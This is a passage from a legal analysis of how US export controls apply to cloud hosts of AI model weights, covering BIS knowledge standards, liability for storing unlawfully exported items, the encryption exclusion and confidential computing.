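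BIS's own statements make it hard to accept that the rule always meant this. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) introduced the "for an entity" wording and also discussed IaaS. Commenters had warned that Chinese companies could get the equivalent of a supercomputer by renting one. BIS answered that it was concerned and "continues to evaluate how it may approach this through a regulatory response" (quoted in National Law Review, 2025). If the same document had already made the largest rentals illegal, that answer would have been the obvious place to mention it.

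BIS could reply that it was deferring only the question of ordinary cloud customers, who use a small share of a data center. That would reconcile the two passages, but the quoted answer doesn't make that distinction. National Law Review concluded in 2025 that the chip rules did not cover IaaS at all.

The May 2025 policy statement supports the same conclusion. In it, BIS tied the license requirement to knowledge of a weapons or military-intelligence use, and did not mention that a license was also required whenever the Chinese company would use more than half of the data center. A seller who relied on the statement could easily have concluded that a large commercial rental was lawful.

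On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance on the 2023 control. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the guidance as a clarification of the requirement. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that it concerned chips sold to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. This supports BIS's claim that location does not matter, but that claim is much easier to defend for a company that buys chips for its own office in Singapore than for one that rents them from somebody else.

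The law firms that have commented are mostly skeptical. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about past data center projects "significant but contestable assertions". National Law Review's November article mocks the idea that a prohibition had existed since 2023 without the industry noticing. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* says that, before the new rule, US export controls did not bar data centers from giving remote access to places where sending the chips would have required a license.

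A company that BIS penalized for a rental in 2024 would have a good argument that it lacked fair warning. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department's new reading of an old regulation, partly because it would have made companies pay heavily for conduct the department had long left alone. The chip rule is much newer than the regulation in that case, and judges tend to defer more to the government on national security. Even so, the 2023 answer on IaaS would count against BIS.

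BIS advises companies that violated the 2023 control, as BIS now interprets it, to submit a voluntary self-disclosure. Disclosure usually reduces a penalty, but it requires a company to report as a violation something it may believe was legal. If the company doesn't disclose and a court later sides with BIS, the maximum civil penalty can be twice the value of the transaction, or $60 million for 1,000 H100s at an assumed price of $30,000 each.

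## What counts as knowledge when the host cannot see the weights

The four views differ on how much a host should have to find out. Under current law, most of a host's duties depend on what it knows. Even the 2009 opinion, the most favorable to hosts, left them responsible for services they knew would assist weapons work. Section 744.24 applies only to someone with knowledge of the restricted use. A host that stores an encrypted model can truthfully say that it has never seen the weights. How far that protects it depends on what counts as knowledge under the EAR and on which violations BIS can penalize without proving knowledge.

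### The definition

Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge of a circumstance more broadly than everyday speech does. It includes both "positive knowledge", meaning certainty or near certainty that the circumstance exists or will occur, and awareness of a "high probability" that it does or will. BIS can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards facts he knows or willfully avoids learning facts.

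Suppose a customer is going to send a model to a company on the Entity List. The host has positive knowledge if the customer says so. Even if nobody tells the host, it is aware of a high probability of the transfer if the customer's staff write from the listed company's email addresses and that company pays the bills. BIS would call it conscious disregard if the account manager noticed both facts and continued the service, and willful avoidance if a director had told the account manager not to check who was paying.

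Carelessness alone is probably not knowledge. The definition treats "reason to know" and "reason to believe" as variants of "know", and in ordinary legal usage those phrases often cover what a sensible person would have worked out. But the rest of the definition is about awareness, meaning what the host actually realized. In 2004 BIS proposed a "reasonable person" standard and wanted to replace "high probability" with "more likely than not". It never adopted the change, which supports this reading. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice, because BIS may argue that a host with several obvious clues must have drawn the conclusion.

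NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement that year in which BIS relied on what an exporter had reason to know, including its awareness of a high probability, and not just on actual knowledge. The article presents this as an escalation, though according to another NYU article the wording has been in the EAR since 1996. It matches the standard in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials, which has to deal with companies that pay an agent and don't ask where the money goes.

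Under BIS's guidance on knowing one's customer, a supplement to part 732 of the EAR, an exporter can generally accept what its customer tells it without checking. If there is a red flag, it has to ask. It also must not cut off information that would reach it "in the normal course of business", for instance by having its salespeople discourage customers from discussing what they will do with the product. BIS warns that such a policy does not protect a company and usually makes its penalty worse. BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeated the rule against self-blinding for companies that supply chips for AI training.

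In the normal course of business, a host receives customers' names, payment records and the size of each order, but not the contents of files that customers encrypted before uploading. Declining to break into those files is therefore not self-blinding, but a policy of never reading the payment records probably would be.

### Why the host cannot see

In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. A company is deliberately ignorant of a fact if it believes the fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. A Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech had copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents but did not tell him about the copying.

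Under *Global-Tech*, willful blindness requires a company to believe that a fact is highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are stricter, because awareness of a high probability is enough even if the company took no such steps. The two conditions in *Global-Tech* are still useful for sorting the reasons why a host cannot see what it holds.

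When a customer encrypts its own model and keeps the key, the host has done nothing to keep itself from seeing the weights. Hospitals and banks encrypt their records this way, and the developer in California has good reason to do the same with its weights. Encryption alone is very weak evidence that a customer has something to hide.

A host that sells confidential computing has deliberately bought hardware that prevents its own staff from seeing the weights. But this doesn't show suspicion, because the host offers the product to everyone before it knows anything about a particular customer. Customers buy it for protection from thieves, including thieves on the host's payroll, and a government that worries about stolen weights should want developers to use it. BIS could still infer knowledge from how a host sells the product. If a salesperson recommends it to a customer that has just asked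 how to avoid export checks, that conduct meets both of the Supreme Court's conditions.

The clearest case of self-blinding is a host that becomes suspicious and then arranges not to learn more. It might move the account to machines it cannot inspect, or stop recording where the customer logs in from. The timing of the change is probably the best evidence, and emails and configuration logs would show it.

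Encryption can prevent a host from seeing what a customer's model does, and the host may be blameless for not knowing. But encryption does not hide who pays for the server, so a host that does not know who its customer is has usually chosen not to ask.

### Liability with and without knowledge

BIS does not have to prove knowledge for every violation. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a federal appeals court held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties on exporters who did not know they were breaking the rules. The case arose under ECRA's predecessor, which, like ECRA, required a guilty state of mind for criminal penalties but did not mention one for civil penalties. So if a host is the exporter, being unable to read the file does not excuse an unlicensed export, though it might reduce the penalty.

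It is less clear what BIS must prove against a company that helped. Section 764.2 makes it a violation to aid or permit another violation. Most areas of law require knowledge for aiding liability, but BIS reads this provision as requiring none, and on that basis it settled 53 alleged violations with FedEx for $500,000 in 2018. An appeals court ruled against FedEx in 2022 without deciding whether BIS's reading was the best one. Because ECRA shields BIS from most ordinary lawsuits, the court considered only whether BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, and concluded that it had not.

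The FedEx ruling is unfavorable to hosts because "permit" could describe almost any company whose machines someone else misuses. A host's best reply is that a carrier handles each parcel and can check the address against a list, while a cloud customer moves its own files without the host's involvement. That argument works for rented machines but is much weaker for a managed platform that copies the model between countries to balance its load.

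Other provisions do require knowledge, including the weapons restrictions, section 744.24 and General Prohibition Ten, which is the most important of them for stored weights. The negligence standard in the Remote Access Security Act would be easier to meet than knowledge. If Commerce wrote rules that used it, BIS could penalize a host that carelessly failed to notice a listed company's email addresses.

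Criminal liability requires the most proof, because under ECRA prosecutors have to show that the defendant acted willfully. Courts generally take this to mean that he knew his conduct was unlawful, even if he did not know which regulation he was breaking. A host that honestly misread the rules therefore has a defense to a criminal charge but not to a civil penalty.

| Kind of liability | What the government must show | Maximum penalty for each violation |
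|---|---|---|
| Civil, as the exporter | An unlicensed export that needed a license | $374,474 (as adjusted in 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
| Civil, for causing, aiding or permitting | On BIS's reading, only the violation and the help | Same |
| Civil, for storing or servicing an item under General Prohibition Ten | Knowledge that a violation has occurred or is about to occur | Same |
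| Criminal | A willful violation | $1 million, and 20 years in prison for individuals |

The maximum civil penalty can be small compared with the cost of training a stolen frontier model, which may have been hundreds of millions of dollars. In its penalty guidelines, BIS generally values the lease of American goods at the price of the lease. If it treated hosting the same way, a customer who rents 40 H100 chips for a year at an assumed $2 an hour each would pay $700,800, and the most BIS could demand for that violation would be twice that, about $1.4 million. Storing a two-terabyte model costs about $50 a month, so the fixed maximum would apply instead.

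BIS can also issue an order denying a company the right to receive American exports, which would be far worse than a fine for a host that needs new Nvidia chips. Under the penalty guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), BIS was more likely to seek such an order in cases of knowing violations, gross negligence or willful blindness. How careful the host was therefore matters even where BIS can penalize it without proving fault.

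### Storing an item after a violation

General Prohibition Ten, which bars storing or servicing an item with knowledge of a violation, is the most direct basis for holding a host of unlawfully exported weights liable. BIS does not have to show that the host exported anything or helped whoever did, so the argument about who counts as the exporter, which protects hosts under the advisory opinions, is irrelevant. The opinions also concern the supply of computing capacity as a service, whereas this prohibition covers what people do with items subject to the EAR, including the weights.

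BIS has applied the prohibition to companies that had no part in the original violation. In May 2025 it warned that using certain Huawei Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world risked breaching it, because the chips had probably been designed or made with American technology and without a required license. BIS thought the public facts about the chips were enough to put buyers on notice.

Data centers have already needed relief from the prohibition. On 31 May 2026, BIS clarified which sales of advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad needed a license. Some data centers were already running chips that had arrived without one, and BIS (2026) told genuine operators that, until further notice, the guidance did not require them to cease the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of those chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026)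 explains that the relief is for data centers that may have received chips without a valid license. The relief would have been unnecessary if BIS thought that operators were free to keep using unlawfully exported equipment. It covers chips and does not mention model weights.

General Prohibition Ten applies only if somebody has violated, or is about to violate, export law. Stealing weights is a crime under other statutes, but it is an export violation only if sending them to their destination required a license. While ECCN 4E091 existed, a thief who sent a large enough closed-weight model to Shanghai would always have needed one. Now that the weights are probably EAR99, he needs one only if a restricted recipient or use is involved. A host could therefore be certain that a file was stolen and had been in China without breaching the prohibition. Removing the control on weights eliminated many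 of the violations that could trigger it.

It is uncertain whether a host must know that the law was broken or only the facts that made up the violation. A host might know that an American model went to a listed company but wrongly believe that no license was needed. The prohibition refers to knowledge "that a violation" occurred, which favors the host. In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court required knowledge that the conduct infringed a patent, not just knowledge of the conduct. BIS would answer that ignorance of the law is no excuse in civil cases, and a host large enough to have an export lawyer should not count on a mistake about the law as a defense.

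### When a data center does not answer

For chips, the November 2026 rule goes further and specifies what follows when a supplier asks a foreign data center how it checks its customers and gets no answer. A&O Shearman and an alert in National Law Review (2026) describe the consequence as a red flag that the supplier has to resolve, while WilmerHale and Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describe it as presumed knowledge.

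Under Note 3 to section 744.24(a)(1), as quoted in National Law Review, a data center's refusal or inability to provide enough information is "a red flag that presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'". The presumption does not apply if the supplier can resolve the red flag before it goes ahead. So a supplier that ships after a refusal, without getting the answer some other way, is in the same position as one that knew about the restricted customers. It cannot argue that the data center may have had an innocent reason for not answering, because "being unable to provide" the information counts the same as declining to.

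Note 3 changes what BIS has to prove. Under the ordinary definition of knowledge, silence is only one piece of evidence, and BIS must persuade a judge that the company was aware of a high probability that the relevant fact was true. Under Note 3, silence is enough unless the supplier can rebut the presumption. Jones Day notes that the rule otherwise uses the EAR's normal definition of knowledge. The wording doesn't settle what happens if a data center refuses to answer, the supplier ships anyway, and the data center turns out to have had no restricted customers. BIS could argue that the presumed knowledge created a license requirement at the moment of shipping, and the supplier could argue that it cannot have known something that was false.

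The presumption applies to the supplier, so a host is not presumed to know that a customer is restricted merely because the customer fails to answer the host's questions. The presumption still affects the host, which cannot tell its chip supplier who controls its customers unless they have told it. In the rule's summary, BIS also says that data centers must perform "robust due diligence on their customers". A host that begins serving a restricted company is itself making a transfer, so the general guidance on red flags applies to it.

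Supplying names will not always be enough, because the rule also covers customers who serve restricted companies, and a host may need to know whom a customer is working for. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that customers may share machines, work may move between connected sites, and intermediaries may obscure who benefits. Katten advises hosts to obtain statements from customers about their use, including whether they will train models, and suggests contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the host audit, suspend and terminate accounts. None of this involves opening a customer's files. A host that runs confidential computing can comply about as easily as any other if it knows its customers, but it is less likely to notice if a customer's statement is false.

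### One customer and three sets of facts

Suppose an American host rents 40 H100s in its Frankfurt data center to a Singapore company. The company encrypts its files, keeps the keys and pays extra for confidential computing, so the host cannot read the weights even while the model is running. The host does not know that the company's parent in Shanghai stole the model from a California developer, or that the parent is on the Entity List. Sending American weights to the parent required a license that nobody had, so a violation has already occurred. The remaining question is what the host is responsible for.

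At first the host sees nothing odd. The company is not on any list, pays on time and says it runs a translation service. General Prohibition Ten does not apply, because the host is unaware of any violation. Section 744.24 does not apply either, since 40 chips are far below the threshold, and the host has committed no crime. Even if Commerce had a negligence standard, the host would probably be safe, because a reasonable host would have found nothing to ask about. The host could still face liability without fault. It is not the exporter if the customer uploaded the file, although it might be if its own systems then copied the file to another country. BIS could also say that the host permitted the violation by accepting the file. On these facts a penalty would be hard to justify, and BIS would have little to gain from one.

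A host may discover that a Shanghai company owns its customer. If the customer had ordered 800 H100s, the host would need a license to continue and could no longer claim that it lacked knowledge. The discovery settles almost nothing about encrypted weights, because a Chinese company may lawfully run its own model or one that anybody can download, and many Chinese labs publish theirs. Chinese ownership does not make it highly probable that an encrypted file is a stolen American model.

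The host should now check the parent's name against the Entity List. A match is a serious red flag, and any unpublished software the host sends the customer may then need a license. A match still does not show where the model came from. General Prohibition Ten probably does not apply yet, but under a negligence standard, a host that learned of the parent and never checked its name would have trouble defending itself. BIS would also find it easier to argue that the host permitted a violation, and much easier to justify the penalty.

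A month later, the developer writes to the host that somebody stole its model in March. It says its logs show the file going first to the Shanghai company's network and then to a server at the host's Frankfurt site, and that the server's address belongs to this customer. The host still cannot open the file, but it now has a detailed account from a party in a position to know, and it already knows that the parent is on the Entity List. Together these facts make an unlawful export highly probable. Unless the host finds good reason to doubt the developer, it risks breaching General Prohibition Ten by continuing to store the file or run the model. If its managers also understand that continuing is illegal and keep the customer for the revenue, they risk prosecution.

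The quality of the warning matters. Writing about a case against Unisol, GW Thompson Law asked whether an outside warning is enough by itself to show that an exporter knew its actions were illegal. The charging letter had not addressed whether the recipient had read the warning. An anonymous message that accuses a customer of theft without giving details does not make theft highly probable, and a rival could send one to cause trouble. But the host still knows about the accusation, and if it deletes the message without asking anyone about it, BIS has evidence of conscious disregard.

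It also matters which of the host's employees received the information. Export Law Blog discussed a case in which BIS charged Amplifier Research, an American electronics firm, with acting with knowledge of illegal exports. The blog pointed out that neither the definition of knowledge nor section 764.2 explains when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. A large host may receive thousands of abuse reports a day. One employee may read the developer's letter while another knows about the customer's Shanghai parent, and perhaps nobody knows both facts. American courts usually attribute to a company what employees learn in the course of their jobs, and some have added together what different employees knew. A host that wants to be safe needs a way to get both facts to the same person.

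Because the host cannot read the weights, it cannot compare them with the developer's, which might quickly clear the customer. It can only ask the customer, who may refuse, and check its own records. If a company still has concerns after asking, BIS's guidance is to refrain from the transaction or submit the facts to BIS and wait. Deleting the file may also violate the prohibition, which covers disposing of an item. The cautious course is to suspend the account, leave the encrypted file where it is and ask BIS for permission to deal with it, which the EAR allow. The host would still be storing the file while it waits, but BIS seems very unlikely to penalize a host that had just reported it.

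The export-control answer would reverse if the parent were an ordinary Shanghai software company that is not on the Entity List and has no military connections, because taking the weights to Shanghai would then probably have needed no license. The developer's letter would prove a theft but not an export violation. The host would still have other reasons to act, since the developer could sue and it is a federal crime to possess a trade secret knowing that it is stolen and intending to benefit someone other than its owner. But if the host consulted only its export-compliance team, the team might say it could keep the customer.

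### Cases against software and cloud companies

BIS does not appear to have published a case penalizing a host for what a customer stored. Its cases against software companies mostly concern which customers they served.

In April 2023, Microsoft agreed to pay more than $3.3 million to settle cases with BIS and OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. BIS's part, about $350,000 after a credit for the sanctions penalty, covered seven violations in 2016 and 2017. Employees of Microsoft's Russian subsidiary had caused another subsidiary to sell licenses that gave two Russian organizations on the Entity List, one of them a state shipbuilder, access to Microsoft's software. OFAC counted 1,339 apparent violations involving customers in Cuba, Iran, Syria and Russia, including occupied Crimea. Microsoft often sold through resellers and lacked complete information about the final customers.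 Its screening also missed some names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. Some Russian employees deliberately evaded the checks, but most of OFAC's case was about customers Microsoft had failed to identify. Microsoft reported the violations itself, which reduced the penalty considerably.

The German software company SAP paid more than $8 million in 2021 to settle with the Justice Department, BIS and OFAC. Users in Iran had downloaded its software thousands of times, and about 2,360 users there had used cloud services run by American companies that SAP had bought. SAP had learned from its own audits that these companies lacked proper export controls, but let them carry on. Its internet records showed where users were, but for years it did not block downloads from Iran. SAP could know all this without opening any customer's files. A host whose security team has told it that customers are logging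 in from an embargoed country would be in much the same position.

Cadence Design Systems, a California company that sells chip design software, is the best example of self-blinding. In July 2025 it agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy and pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its Chinese subsidiary had sold products to China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the Entity List, under the name of a front organization. According to the Justice Department, an employee told colleagues to use the front's name in English and to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. An outside auditor could not have identified the university from the front's name in the order records, but the employee's instruction showed that the employees knew who the customer was.

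## Whether encryption takes hosted weights outside export controls

A host that cannot read a customer's encrypted file can argue that it did not know what the file contained, but it may have a better argument that no export took place. Under section 734.18(a)(5) of the EAR, sending or storing properly encrypted technology is not an export, reexport or transfer. BIS added this exclusion in 2016 to clarify how the controls apply to technology that people send and store electronically, including in the cloud (*Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, 2016).

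The encryption exclusion matters only where an export would otherwise need a license. Since November 2026 that has mainly meant exports of weights to restricted recipients or for restricted uses. The exclusion would matter much more if BIS listed weights again. While ECCN 4E091 existed, a developer needed a license to give a large closed model to a Brazilian host, but under the exclusion's wording it could have kept an encrypted copy on that host's disks without one.

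### The four conditions

BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* covers "sending, taking, or storing" technology or software. The material must be unclassified, which in the 2016 rule means that the government has not classified it as national security information. Commercial weights meet this condition even if they are trade secrets, but a model that a government agency trained on secret documents might not.

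The second condition is end-to-end encryption, and its definition causes most of the difficulty with hosted models. The definition requires that the data stay encrypted all the way from the sender (the originator) to the intended recipient, and that "the means of decryption are not provided to any third party". One company can be both originator and recipient, for example when a developer stores its own backup. The encryption may also start and stop at each party's "in-country security boundary". A developer can therefore keep the weights unencrypted on its office network in California, as long as it encrypts them before sending them to Frankfurt.

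BIS's June 2015 proposal listed internet, application and cloud service providers among the third parties that must not receive the means of decryption. The final text dropped the list, but "any third party" is still broad enough to include them.

The third condition requires the encryption hardware or software to comply with FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, "or its successors". The user must also manage keys in line with current guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Other methods qualify if they are equally or more effective.

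FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2, a standard under which NIST and its Canadian counterpart certified products. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported on 21 September 2026 that the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates had moved to a historical list that day. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* allows organizations to keep buying and using products with those certificates for existing systems. Many replacements were not ready in July, when FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, counted 614 full certifications under the new standard, 285 products under review and 234 still in laboratories.

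A host with an older encryption product did not lose the exclusion on 21 September. The regulation requires products "compliant with" the standard and does not mention certificates, and an older product might also qualify as an equally effective method. But the certificate was convenient proof, and the host may now have to show by other means that its encryption is good enough. The requirements may also become stricter soon, since NIST said on 3 December that it would retire encryption vulnerable to quantum computers sooner than planned, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

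Finally, nobody may intentionally store the file in a Country Group D:5 country. That group includes China and Russia, though the condition does not name Russia. The exclusion appears to allow encrypted storage in Macau, which is outside the group and which BIS's chip rules therefore name separately. Data that only passes through a country over the internet does not count as stored there.

The regulation does not specify whose intention counts. Suppose the developer chooses to store the file in Frankfurt, but the host's software also copies it to Shanghai. The developer did not intend the Shanghai copy, but the host's engineers may have intended it when they configured the software. The developer would then have a good claim to the exclusion, but the host would have a poor one.

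### Handing over the key

Suppose the developer sends an encrypted model to a partner in Munich on Monday and emails the key on Friday. Monday's transfer is not an export if the file meets the four conditions, but emailing the key may still require authorization. Under BIS's *§ 734.19 Transfer of access information*, anyone who transfers access information (which includes decryption keys, passwords and network access codes) needs the same kind of authorization as for the technology itself if they know the transfer will cause an unauthorized release.

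If the partner is an ordinary German company, sending the key probably requires no license, because sending the unencrypted weights would not require one. If the partner is on the Entity List, the violation occurs when the key is emailed.

The deemed-export rules leave out object code, which weights resemble, but a note to section 734.19 covers both object code and source code. A developer therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the key only decrypted something people cannot read.

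Section 734.19 is more lenient than the ordinary export rule in that it requires knowledge. BIS can penalize a developer that mistakenly emails unencrypted weights to a listed company, but a developer that sends a decryption key to an impostor it honestly believes is an authorized partner has a defense under this section. Keeping the key separate from the encrypted file therefore protects an honest developer against theft and, to some extent, against penalties for being deceived.

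A login to a hosted model is harder to classify. The user's password or access code doesn't decrypt anything, since the weights stay on the host's machine. However, BIS clarified its controls on software keys in December 2024, and CustomsMobile's *Transfer of access information* reproduces the resulting paragraph, which covers keys that let people use software or hardware. Read literally, that could include a code for using a model on someone else's server, but this would be a considerable stretch, because BIS was apparently thinking of license keys for software tools and its 2014 opinion treated online use of software as not an export.

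### Whom the exclusion protects

The exclusion depends on what someone does with the file, so it can protect a host as well as the developer. The 2009 opinion left open who is the exporter when a host copies a customer's file abroad on its own initiative. Under the exclusion, there is no exporter if the encryption meets all four conditions.

The encryption exclusion also covers storage with companies on the Entity List. The list restricts exports, reexports and transfers to those companies, and storing a properly encrypted file is none of these. On that wording, the developer could keep an encrypted backup with a listed host in Singapore, but it would need a license to send that host any software to manage the backup.

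Many of a host's duties do not depend on moving the weights. Section 744.24, the limits on American support for foreign military intelligence and Treasury sanctions all apply even if every file is encrypted. The encryption exclusion also does not exempt a host from General Prohibition Ten, which covers storage whether or not it is an export.

The encryption exclusion can also cover stolen weights, because its four conditions do not depend on who owns the file. If an engineer in Shanghai steals weights, encrypts them and stores them on a server in Frankfurt, the theft is still a crime, but the stored copy may not be an export. He loses the exclusion if he stores a copy in China, and he also needs authorization if he uses the key to release controlled technology to himself.

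### Uploading and storing the weights

Most uploads to a host rely on the encryption built into web connections, which protects the file between the customer's computer and the host's server. The host's software then decrypts the file and usually encrypts it again before writing it to disk. Hosts advertise this as encryption "in transit and at rest", but it is not end-to-end encryption for the customer, because the host briefly has the readable file and afterwards holds the key. If the developer uploads its weights from California to Frankfurt this way, the upload is an ordinary export.

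Uploading weights from California to Virginia is not an export, whether or not the file is encrypted. The export question arises if the host later copies the file to Frankfurt over its own encrypted network. The host could claim to be both originator and recipient, with the file encrypted all the way between its American and German security boundaries. That reading fits the rule's wording, but the host would be describing itself as the party that sent the file abroad, which would undercut its usual position that the customer is the exporter. It would also still have to keep its German staff from reading restricted technology.

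The exclusion works well if the developer encrypts the weights on its own computers, uploads the encrypted file and keeps the key. The host's staff can then copy, move and back up the file but cannot read the weights. Under paragraph (c) of section 734.18, their ability to access the encrypted file is not a release or an export. That provision protects a host with foreign administrators more firmly than the 2011 advisory opinion does, because it is part of the regulations.

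Many customers leave the key with the host's key service instead. These services generally keep keys in tamper-resistant hardware from which even the host's staff cannot extract them, and use a key only when the customer's account allows it. The host still looks very much like a third party with the means of decryption, because its hardware holds the key and its systems determine whether an instruction to decrypt is genuine. The host can argue that nobody has provided the key to any person, but a customer that needs the exclusion should keep the key elsewhere.

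### Running the model

The exclusion is a poor fit for a running model, because on an ordinary rented machine the weights sit unencrypted in memory that the host's administrators can inspect. Computing directly on encrypted data is possible but extremely slow for large models.

The developer can still argue that the exclusion applies. It is both originator and recipient, and it might claim that its rented server in Frankfurt is inside its own security boundary in Germany. The weights would then have reached the recipient encrypted, and the recipient could use them as it chose afterwards. Section 734.18 does not define a security boundary, and many companies treat rented machines as part of their networks.

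BIS could reply that a boundary is not the developer's if the host can reach inside it. On that view, the weights become readable in a third party's hands before they reach anywhere the developer controls. This is the better reading for ordinary machines. The exclusion makes sense because a person who holds an encrypted file cannot use it, whereas a host that can read the memory can take the whole model. In 2016 BIS was dealing with files like technical drawings, which someone stores in the cloud and later decrypts on their own computer. A hosted model has to be decrypted on the host's premises to be useful.

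On a managed platform or in a resale arrangement, the developer has little to argue with, because the host's own software decrypts the weights.

If the exclusion is lost, copying the weights from Virginia to Frankfurt was an ordinary export, but running the model does not become illegal. The usual rules decide whether the export needed a license. For a developer that serves German banks from Frankfurt, it probably did not.

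Answering questions does not change the legal position of the weights, which stay in the machine's memory. The answers do leave the machine, and an encrypted connection protects them only from eavesdroppers, since the user can read them. If an answer contains unpublished, controlled technology, the user has received that technology.

Encrypting the weights would not have helped Anthropic in June 2026 either. Commerce's letter implied that making a model available to foreigners is itself an export. If so, the security of the weights does not affect whether an export has occurred.

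### Whether confidential computing changes the answer

Confidential computing is the most serious attempt to keep a model protected while it runs. The customer withholds the key until the machine proves what hardware and software it is running, a process called remote attestation. In a typical arrangement:

1. The host starts a virtual machine on a processor that encrypts that machine's memory, using a key that stays inside the chip.
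2. The processor calculates a digital fingerprint of the software that has started and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The virtual machine sends this signed report to a server that the customer controls. The report includes a random number the server has just supplied, so that nobody can reuse an old report, and a public key the virtual machine has just created.
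4. The customer's server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of software it trusts.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the model's key so that only that virtual machine can open it. The virtual machine then decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

The AI chips must also prove their state, and the processor encrypts the data it sends them. Nvidia's chips have supported this since the H100. If it works, the host's administrators see only encrypted data, even while the model answers questions.

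Section 734.18 does not mention processing or confidential computing, so the argument depends on whether the customer has "provided" the means of decryption to a third party. The customer can say that it has not, because it gave the key to its own program, after checking that the program was genuine, on a machine that prevents the host from accessing the protected memory. The security boundary would then surround that memory, with the host outside it.

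One argument against applying the encryption exclusion is that the host owns the chip that decrypts the weights, and the readable weights are inside it. BIS could also argue that the exclusion covers sending, taking and storing, not running a model. The customer's best answer is that the EAR do not generally require a license to run a program, so the exclusion only has to cover getting the weights to Frankfurt.

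The protection is also weakest against whoever physically possesses the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment costing under $1,000, they read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems. They could then forge the reports that customers rely on in step 4. Chip makers generally do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks, so a customer still has to trust the host not to tamper with its own hardware.

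This is a reason for caution, but probably not a decisive one. The regulation requires encryption that meets a recognized standard, which need not be unbreakable. When a customer runs its own software on a rented machine and keeps control of the key server, it can reasonably claim that the host is not a third party with the means of decryption. The claim is much weaker on a managed platform, where the protected machine runs software that the host wrote and can update. In that case, the fingerprint proves only that the customer is handing the key to the host's genuine software.

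Even if BIS decided that encryption does not take hosted weights outside export controls, confidential computing would help a host show that it had not released them to foreign staff. The ability to read the weights is not itself a release, but a host that uses ordinary machines may have to show from its logs that no foreign administrator read the memory. With confidential computing, the host has good evidence that none could have done so without a physical attack.

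### The rules for military technology, and in Europe

The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which control weapons and the technical data for making and using them, would cover few commercial models. They have an exclusion for encrypted data similar to the EAR's, but eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* is stricter in several ways.

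| Condition | EAR, section 734.18 | ITAR, section 120.54 |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative to FIPS-compliant products | Equally or more effective methods | Strength at least comparable to 128-bit AES, a standard cipher |
| Intended recipient | No limit | The originator, a US person in the United States, or someone authorized to receive the data |
| Forbidden countries | No intentional storage in Country Group D:5 | No intentional storage in, or sending to a person in, a country on the State Department's own list |
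| Sending from a forbidden country | No rule | Not allowed |

The limit on recipients is the most important difference. Under the ITAR, a company cannot rely on the exclusion to send an encrypted file to an unauthorized partner in Munich, even if it never sends the key. The EAR exclusion allows the transfer and restricts handing over the key instead, so it relies on the company controlling its keys well. An earlier version of the ITAR exclusion, which JD Supra compares with the EAR text, also named Russia separately from the State Department's list, but the current version does not.

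The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation has no equivalent exclusion. Its definition of an export includes sending technology electronically outside the EU and making it available electronically to people there. A French lab that stores an encrypted model in Virginia has sent a file abroad but has not made a readable copy available to anyone there. National authorities handle most export licensing in the EU, so the lab would have to ask the French authority which fact matters more.

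British guidance published in 2021 puts more weight on where the sender and intended recipient are than on where the server is. A London company that stores files on a server in Virginia for its staff in Britain generally does not export them merely by doing so, if it prevents people abroad from accessing them. Encryption is one way to do that. This approach suits running a model better than the American exclusion does, because it does not require the data to stay encrypted throughout. Its weakness is that it depends on the company correctly judging who has access.

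### Encouraging security or encouraging hosts not to look

Supporters of the exclusion can argue that it gives companies a legal reason to encrypt their technology, which a government worried about theft would want them to do anyway. Someone who steals an encrypted model from a disk in Frankfurt cannot use it without the key. Without the exclusion, a company with controlled technology would have to trace every backup its host makes, and encrypting the backups would bring no legal benefit.

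Critics can argue that the exclusion discourages hosts from checking what they store. Suppose one host manages its customers' keys and scans uploads for stolen files, while another accepts only files that customers have encrypted themselves. Storage at the first host falls outside the exclusion, and its scans may give it knowledge of a violation. The second host qualifies for the exclusion and never learns what it holds. A thief would choose the second host, and a lawyer might advise the first to adopt the same policy.

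The objection is weaker for storage than it seems. A stored model does nothing until somebody runs it, and running it on an ordinary rented machine makes the weights readable, which probably ends the exclusion. The second host must still screen its customers and cannot ignore a credible report of theft. The first host currently faces little extra risk, since most weights can go to most places without a license.

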